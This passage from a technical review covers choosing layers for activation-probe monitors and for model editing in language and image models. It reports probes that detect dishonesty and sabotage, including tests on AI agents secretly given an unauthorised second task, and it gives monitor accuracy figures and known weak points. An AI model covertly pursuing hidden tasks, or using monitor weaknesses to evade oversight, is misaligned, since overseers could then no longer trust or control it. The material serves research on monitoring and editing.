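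Many researchers who build monitors already use separate data to choose a layer and to test the monitor. McKenzie and colleagues chose their layer on synthetic data and reported results on other datasets. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses only training data to choose the layer, and takes the earliest one with the highest cross-validated AUROC. Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, also kept related examples together. Their probes predicted whether a document was relevant to a search query, and they put all the documents for one query in the same set so that a probe couldn't gain from having seen the query in training.

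Rare concepts leave little data for choosing a layer or other settings. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes for spam and dishonesty on as few as one to ten positive examples. They set no examples aside for choosing settings and fixed the layer in advance, at layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B for dishonesty. Adding many negative examples raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on both tasks, compared with using equal numbers of positives and negatives. They acknowledge that nobody knows the best layer in advance, so their fixed choice avoids selection bias but may be a poor one.

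### Several layers, or many tokens

Reading several layers reduces the risk of choosing a bad one. It can also make the score less noisy, by an amount that depends on how similar the layers are. If each of k layers gives a score with random error σ, and the errors have correlation r, the error of the average is:

σ √((1 + (k − 1) r) / k)

With six layers, the error falls by 35% when the correlation is 0.3, but by only 4% when it is 0.9. The reduction is larger when layers hold separate information than when they mostly carry copies, which may help explain why earlier comparisons of all-layer and single-layer probes gave mixed results.

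In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used six layers spread evenly from 30% to 90% of a model's depth to detect dishonesty and sabotage. Their simplest monitor trains a linear probe at each layer and averages the scores, leaving out layers where the probe fitted its training data badly. Their most flexible monitor is a small transformer that combines information first across tokens and then across layers. They trained on 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model's last reply contained a statement it had reason to believe was false.

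Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on AI agents that had secret instructions to carry out a second, unauthorised task. After each action, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores after the answers "Yes" and "No". The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the text of the agent's actions. On another set, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The probes' advantage is small, but they need far less computation. All four probe designs read the same six layers, so comparing them cannot show how much reading several layers improves on reading one.

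Google DeepMind took a different approach for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used a single layer from the middle of the model and concentrated on how to combine tokens. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, where a few harmful sentences can be lost among thousands of harmless tokens. Their MultiMax probe takes the highest score instead of an average:

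score = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

Here y_j is the processed activation at token j, and each v_h is a direction the probe has learned. A short harmful passage then counts as much in a long prompt as in a short one. They found that good results also required varied training data.

The finished system uses two thresholds to accept the probe's decision when the score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash judging 8% of prompts, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. Doubtful cases need not lie near the median for this rule to apply. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes now deployed in Gemini, so a deployed monitor can work from one middle layer if its builders handle the tokens well.

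### A procedure for choosing the layer

These experiments suggest the following procedure for a language model. Some of the steps are a matter of judgement.

1. Decide how many false alarms are acceptable and collect enough negative examples to measure that rate. With 200 negatives, a false-alarm rate of 1% means two examples and has a standard error of 0.7 points. With 10,000, the standard error is 0.1 points.
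2. Include harmless examples that share the vocabulary of harmful ones, and positive examples that imply the concept without naming it. McKenzie and colleagues' probe flagged a harmless question about a food delivery because it contained the word "emergency".
3. Divide the examples into training, selection and final test sets, keeping together all examples from the same conversation, event or query. The final test set should come from a different source, and should cover every language the monitor will meet.
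4. Train the kind of probe that will be deployed at every third layer or so. Standardise the activations using the training set alone, and try reading the last token as well as combining all tokens.
5. Reject layers where an irrelevant sentence changes the score or a denial counts as the concept. Also reject those where the probe does no better than a classifier based on word counts.
6. On the selection set, compare the remaining layers by how many positives they catch at the acceptable false-alarm rate. If several neighbouring layers do about equally well, take one from the middle of the group, since the exact order is mostly luck. If good layers lie far apart, as they may for a concept with several peaks, test an average of their scores.
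7. Set the threshold on the selection set too, then run the final test once.
8. Repeat the selection whenever the model is retrained. In the version of Gemma 4 12B before instruction tuning, only layers 27 and 45 passed Wu and Shi's checks for intent to harm, and none passed for concern for others or self-interest.

With very few positive examples, step 6 is unreliable. Averaging a few layers spread through the network is probably safer than using only the highest-scoring layer.

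### Image and video generators

The advice for image and video generators comes from probing experiments, not from monitors in use. The same procedure applies to a GAN, and layers about a third of the way through are a sensible starting point for objects. A diffusion model also requires choosing a noise level, so 30 layers and ten noise levels give 300 candidates. If 300 independent probes each had a true accuracy of 90%, the best would score about 96% on 200 examples by chance. This makes it even more important to run a final test of the chosen probe on separate examples.

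The noise level also determines how early a monitor can act. Since an image's composition is partly readable at the first step of generation, a monitor for large objects could stop an unwanted picture before the model has finished it. Fine categories are easier to read at lower noise, so a monitor for them would have to wait for later steps. Checking at several steps catches more but also raises the chance of a false alarm. Ten independent checks with a false-alarm rate of 1% each would wrongly flag 9.6% of pictures. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring steps are similar, but builders should set the threshold for the whole series of checks rather than for each one.

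The training examples should come from the generation process that the monitor will watch, and their labels from the finished pictures. Esmati and colleagues' probe for physical plausibility became much less accurate when they recovered the model's states in fewer steps, so a probe may not stay accurate if the number of steps changes. Because the activations also carry information about the text prompt, the probe must be compared with a classifier that reads only the prompt. If the classifier does as well, the monitor adds nothing to a text filter. The most important cases are pictures that contain something absent from the prompt or lack something specified in it.

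## Where to make an edit

An edit changes a network's weights or activations so that its output changes. A monitor can use any layer where the concept is readable, but an edit works only at a place that the rest of the network depends on. The edit must also leave unrelated outputs unchanged. For example, a language model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should do so however the question is worded, but should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle.

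Many editing methods start by locating the concept in the network, assuming that the best place to change it is where it is stored. Experiments on facts in language models provide little support for this assumption, but some experiments on image generators do support it.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find the activations that lead a language model to recall a fact. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle", they run the model three times:

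1. In the clean run, they give the model the normal prompt and store all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" usually falls.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the stored activation at one token and one layer. The later layers then compute as usual.

The effect of that activation is the probability it recovers:

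effect = P(answer | noisy subject, one activation restored) − P(answer | noisy subject)

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Late layers at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, as expected, because the model produces its answer there.

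Meng and colleagues recovered up to 6.6 points by restoring only the feedforward outputs at the subject's last token, compared with 1.6 points for attention. They proposed that feedforward steps in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers copies those facts to the end of the prompt.

### Rewriting a fact with ROME

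To test this proposal, Meng and colleagues rewrote facts in a single feedforward step, with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). The last part of a feedforward step multiplies the widened vector by a matrix W. ROME treats W as a memory. A vector k that identifies the subject (the key) goes in, and a vector v that holds facts about the subject (the value) comes out, so that v = Wk. The edit has three steps:

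1. Find the subject's key, k\*. Run the model on the subject's name after 50 short random beginnings, and average the widened vectors at the last token of the name.
2. Find a new value, v\*. Search for the output vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the feedforward step's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones.
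3. Change W so that k\* produces v\*:

W_new = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C describes how keys vary in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying W_new by k\* gives v\*, because the last factor cancels. For any other key k, the output changes by a fraction of v\* − Wk\*:

fraction = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Suppose C is the identity matrix and k\* is (1, 0). A subject with the key (0, 1) keeps its old output, but one with the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of the change. The edit can therefore also change the outputs of subjects with similar keys.

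Meng and colleagues tested the method on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. The table shows results for 7,500 of them in GPT-2 XL. The first two columns give the percentage of prompts for which the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The third gives the percentage of prompts about similar subjects for which the old, correct answer was still more probable.

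| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning spread the new answer to similar subjects, and limited fine-tuning often failed on paraphrases. ROME largely avoided both problems, though human raters found its text somewhat less fluent than text from limited fine-tuning. ROME's edits work in only one direction, so changing "The Space Needle is in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle".

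Meng and colleagues then applied ROME at different tokens and layers. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalised best at the 18th layer, close to the peak in the tracing results. They took this to confirm that tracing had found where the model stores facts. However, they compared two averages over many facts, so the match does not show that tracing a particular fact reveals where to edit it.

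### A test on individual facts

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison fact by fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers, and edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers. They measured success as a share of the largest possible improvement:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the new answer. Many facts had their largest tracing effect in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside layers 4–9, which editors usually change. Yet edits at layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, scored 99% on average. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at that layer and the edit's success was −0.13, and it was close to zero in most other layers.

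In a regression predicting the rewrite score, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added only 0.1 percentage points.

These percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so much of the 94.7% must come from the last layer's poor results, and tracing had little variation left to explain. But this can't account for the whole finding. Hase and colleagues also used four editing methods to try erasing a fact, strengthening it, restoring the output of the corrupted run, and forcing the correct answer despite a noisy subject. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, yet it never added more than 3.2 points.

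The result for erasing is especially surprising because removing a fact would seem to require knowing where it is. Tracing was most informative when the edit forced the right answer despite noise, a task that closely resembles tracing itself. Even then, Hase and colleagues found that ignoring the tracing results and always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better.

One objection, made in the LessWrong post *But is it really in Rome?*, is that its version of tracing restores ten layers at once and so cannot identify a single layer, whereas ROME edits only one. Hase and colleagues had tried several window sizes, and had also edited five layers together to match a five-layer trace, but neither change made tracing much more useful. Their tests leave open whether the result holds for much larger models, or for knowledge more complicated than short factual statements.

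Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what other layers have added to the residual stream. Many layers could store a given fact, although only some do. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact. If so, tracing shows where the model stores a fact, but someone editing the model needs to know where a new fact would take effect.

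### Later work on language models

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited every fact at every layer of three models to find the best layer for each fact. They compared these layers with the single layer that did best on average. On four of the five datasets, the single layer was at most a few points worse wherever they reported both scores clearly. The gaps were largest on WikiBio. The table gives the share of each edit that the model reproduced.

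| Model | Best layer for each fact | Best fixed layer | Layer chosen by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.890 | 0.826 | 0.689 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.930 | 0.854 | 0.682 |

The first column is an upper limit that no editor could reach in practice, because it uses the result of every trial. The second is also slightly inflated, because Datta and colleagues chose the fixed layer using the same facts. But a layer chosen on other data generally did well too, and a lead of 14 to 17 points over tracing is large. To avoid editing at every layer, they developed a method that estimates the best layer from the gradients for the old and new answers. This method also chose better layers than tracing did.

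Some editing methods choose a layer for each fact instead of using a fixed one. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) picks the layer whose feedforward units respond most strongly to the fact, then edits that layer and its two neighbours. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, applies ROME at a software toolkit's default layer without tracing. Hase and Datta's findings suggest that skipping the tracing does little harm if the default layer suits the model.

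Tracing did help slightly in Gemma3, a model that takes in images as well as text. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways to choose which layers to edit. Edits succeeded 95.2% of the time in layers chosen by tracing and 94.8% of the time in the last three layers. Tracing also scored higher on a stricter test of generalisation (75.0% against 70.9%), but lower on a stricter test of leaving other knowledge unchanged (17.4% against 19.8%). The last layers are a weak baseline, because they were also the worst place for ROME in GPT-J. A fixed layer nearer the middle might have done as well as the traced ones.

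Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, asked whether the best place for an edit depends on autoregressive training. They compared autoregressive language models with models that fill in masked tokens in any order and let each position attend to the whole text. In both kinds of model, tracing pointed to the early-to-middle feedforward steps at the subject's last token, though the peaks were weaker and broader in the masked models. One masked model, Dream, started from the weights of an autoregressive model and could have inherited this location, but another, LLaDA, was trained from scratch.

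The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced layers but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by trying edits. Even at well-chosen layers, edits with a one-token answer worked well in both kinds of model, but success fell sharply in the masked models for longer answers such as "Inter Miami". The method had optimised the edit with the whole answer masked, but during generation the answer can also be partly filled in, with only "Inter" or only "Miami" in place. Including these partly filled states in the optimisation restored much of the lost performance. The problem could easily go unnoticed in standard tests, since about 98% of CounterFact's answers are a single token for LLaDA.

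### Swapping prompts in Stable Diffusion

In early work on Stable Diffusion 1.5, causal tracing showed that knowledge about styles, objects and facts was spread through the U-Net but concentrated in the first layer of CLIP's text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors. Researchers could then edit that layer to remove an artist's style. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei et al., 2024) reports a similar layer in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but none in Stable Diffusion XL or DeepFloyd. The paper suggests that such a layer appears only when a model uses a single CLIP encoder. Stable Diffusion XL combines two encoders, and DeepFloyd uses one of a different type.

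Their alternative, LocoGen, works on the U-Net's cross-attention layers, through which the image receives information from the prompt. Normally every such layer receives the same prompt. LocoGen gives a group of m neighbouring layers a different one:

1. Give the group "a painting of a house", while all other layers receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh".
2. Generate pictures and use CLIP to measure how well they match the original prompt.
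3. Repeat for every group of m neighbours and choose the one that lowers the match most. For a fact, choose the group that makes the picture match the new prompt best.
4. Use the smallest m for which the change is large enough.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two layers starting at layer 6 controlled objects and facts, and two starting at layer 8 controlled style. In SD-XL, which has 70 cross-attention layers, the object group started at layer 15 and the style group at layer 45. The object layers came before the style layers in both models, as in the layer edits of StyleGAN. Schaerf found a different order in Stable Diffusion 1.4, with surface layers before content layers, but swapped image activations rather than text.

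Basu and colleagues then changed the matrices that take the prompt as input in the selected layers. In most of the models, they could remove styles, alter trademarked characters and update facts. LocoGen did not find a stable location in DeepFloyd, where the best layers varied by prompt. This seriously limits permanent edits, which have to work for prompts the editor has not tried.

### Scoring the blocks of diffusion transformers

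LocoGen has to generate new pictures for every group of layers. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, avoided this search by measuring how much the concept's words contribute to the image at each transformer block (layer). The contribution of text token j to image position i is:

contribution = ‖Σ_h a_ij^h v_j^h W_o^h‖

Here h is one of the block's attention heads, a is the weight that position i gives to token j, v is the information the token supplies, and W_o is the head's output matrix. Zarei and colleagues averaged this score over positions, prompts and random seeds, and selected the blocks with the highest averages.

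Researchers tested PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA on six categories of knowledge: artistic styles, celebrities, sensitive content, copyrighted characters, landmarks and animals. To check the blocks they had selected, they replaced "the Batman" with "a character" in the prompt those blocks received. Knowledge was concentrated in a few blocks of SANA and spread more widely in PixArt-α. In FLUX, removing copyrighted characters, landmarks and celebrities took changes to fewer blocks than removing animals. The number also varied within a category. Four of PixArt-α's 28 blocks were enough to remove the styles of about 80% of artists, but removing Van Gogh's took about 12.

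Choosing blocks by score worked nearly as well as searching for them. In PixArt-α, the six blocks with the highest scores lowered a measure of style similarity by 0.070, compared with 0.081 for the best six neighbouring blocks found by the search. The search took about 28 times as long.

Zarei and colleagues then fine-tuned only the selected blocks of PixArt-α. To teach the model a new subject, such as a particular dog, they fine-tuned nine of the 28 blocks. The resulting pictures followed prompts more closely than those from full fine-tuning, and other breeds changed less in appearance. To remove an artist's style, they fine-tuned five blocks. This removed the style about as well as full fine-tuning, altered other styles less, and used about 30% less memory.

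The comparison with all 28 blocks doesn't establish that the benefit comes from the scores, because changing fewer blocks might do less damage whichever blocks an editor chooses. Fine-tuning five random blocks would have tested this.

### Editing by depth and stage of generation

In a diffusion model, the right place to make an edit may change during generation. *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) tracks concepts across depth and time with one sparse autoencoder trained on four blocks of SD-XL's U-Net at all 50 steps. Because the blocks share one list of features, the same feature can be compared between them.

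As generation proceeded, the down-sampling block's share of the activity for a concept generally fell, while the bottleneck and an up-sampling block contributed more. A concept's five strongest features in the down-sampling block also changed, and their overlap with those at the start fell from 0.746 to 0.485. An edit to one fixed set of features in one block could therefore miss part of the concept.

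Lei and Yao erased a concept by subtracting the contribution of ten features per block that were more active for prompts with the concept than without it. On 142 standard test prompts, this reduced the number of pictures with detected nudity from 59 to one. The best of five earlier methods left 16. On a separate set of 139 prompts that had all produced such pictures, the only remaining detection was of a bare foot.

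Styles were harder to erase, and using 50 features per block usually only weakened them. Related concepts also interfered with one another. One feature responded to cats, dogs and horses, and erasing a horse could leave a person with a similar outline in its place. Since the method can act on several blocks, its success does not show which blocks must be edited.

The most detailed map of this kind comes from image models that are autoregressive in an unusual way. They don't predict one patch after another, but a whole coarse picture first and then finer and finer versions, called scales. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, introduced a method, LoCo, that scores every combination of layer, scale and position in the picture:

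score(ℓ, s, p) = ‖[Σ_j a_pj^1 v_j^1 ; … ; Σ_j a_pj^H v_j^H]‖

The sums run over the concept's text tokens, and the semicolons mean that the results from all H attention heads are joined into one vector. As in Zarei and colleagues' formula, a is the attention weight and v is the information from the token. Averaging over prompts gives the map, and an editor selects the top 5% of its entries.

LoCo offers two kinds of edit. The first needs no training and gives the selected places a neutral prompt, such as "a person" instead of "the Batman". The second fine-tunes small added matrices that act only at those places. Jiang and colleagues tested both on Infinity-8B with 4,703 prompts that often lead to unsafe pictures. They measured the quality of ordinary pictures by the Fréchet inception distance (lower is better).

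| Edit to Infinity-8B | Nudity detections | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 211 | 29.3 |
| Neutral prompt at top 5%, no training | 55 | 52.4 |
| Fine-tuning, top 5% | 75 | 29.9 |
| Fine-tuning, whole model | 82 | 30.1 |
| Fine-tuning, chosen by layer and scale | 87 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning, chosen by layer only | 96 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuning, chosen by scale only | 159 | 48.2 |

The edit without training removed the most nudity of these seven but made ordinary pictures much worse. Fine-tuning the same 5% removed slightly less nudity and almost preserved the quality of ordinary pictures. A low number of detections alone is a poor measure of an edit. An earlier method, CAT, left only 25 detections, but its distance rose to 170.7 because it often drew generic clothed figures whatever the prompt.

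Choosing where to edit by layer alone was worse than fine-tuning the whole model, both for removing nudity and for preserving quality. In this model, depth alone doesn't locate the edit precisely enough. The scale also matters, because Jiang and colleagues report that 94.7% of the targeted signal was in the first two of ten scales, before the picture has any fine detail.

Jiang and colleagues also ran a control that the diffusion transformer study lacked. Across 500 prompts for Infinity, they compared the top 5% of positions with a random 5% and the lowest-ranked 5%. They used CLIP to measure how strongly the concept remained and how well the picture still matched the rest of the prompt.

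| Positions edited | Concept (lower is better) | Rest of the picture (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| Top 5% | 0.185 | 0.311 |
| Random 5% | 0.252 | 0.264 |
| Lowest 5% | 0.282 | 0.311 |

The lowest-ranked positions are a weak control because they receive almost nothing from the concept's words, so editing them could hardly remove the concept. Random positions are a fairer control. Editing them removed less of the concept and did more damage than editing the top 5%, so the advantage of the top 5% depends on which positions are edited, not only on how few.

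### When locating the concept helped

| Network | How researchers chose the place | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Tracing each fact | Choice of layer alone | Almost no extra information |
| GPT-2 XL and Gemma3-12B | Tracing | Fixed layer chosen by trial edits | Worse on WikiBio |
| Gemma3 with images | Tracing | Last three layers | Slightly better on most measures |
| PixArt-α | Contribution of the concept's words | All blocks | Similar removal, less damage |
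| Infinity-8B | The same, by layer, scale and position | Random positions | More removal, less damage |

Locating the concept helped most when the edit changed the same route through the network that had been measured. LocoGen, Zarei and colleagues' score and LoCo all measure how the prompt's words reach the image, and the edits change what passes along that route. By contrast, causal tracing measures which activations can restore an old fact, while ROME writes a new fact that later layers will use.

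This difference is probably not the whole reason. Hase and colleagues made their edits resemble tracing and gained only about three points. The residual stream may matter more, because later layers can use a new fact wherever it entered, so an edit can succeed at many depths. The image studies also used an easier test. None of them tested whether a concept's own map predicts an edit's success better than the average map for all concepts, which is the test that tracing failed in GPT-J. Researchers could run it by editing each block of a diffusion transformer in turn, for many concepts, and repeating the regression.

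For a language model, trying the intended edit is a safer way to choose the layer than tracing. An editor can apply the edit to a sample of facts at every few layers, starting in the early-to-middle ones, and count successes on the statement itself, on paraphrases and on similar subjects. The sample should include answers as long as those the model will need to give, and the final test should use facts outside the sample. For an image generator, measuring the contribution of the concept's words takes little compute and helps narrow down the layers and the steps or scales. The editor should then compare the chosen places with a random set of the same size, and check pictures unrelated to the concept.
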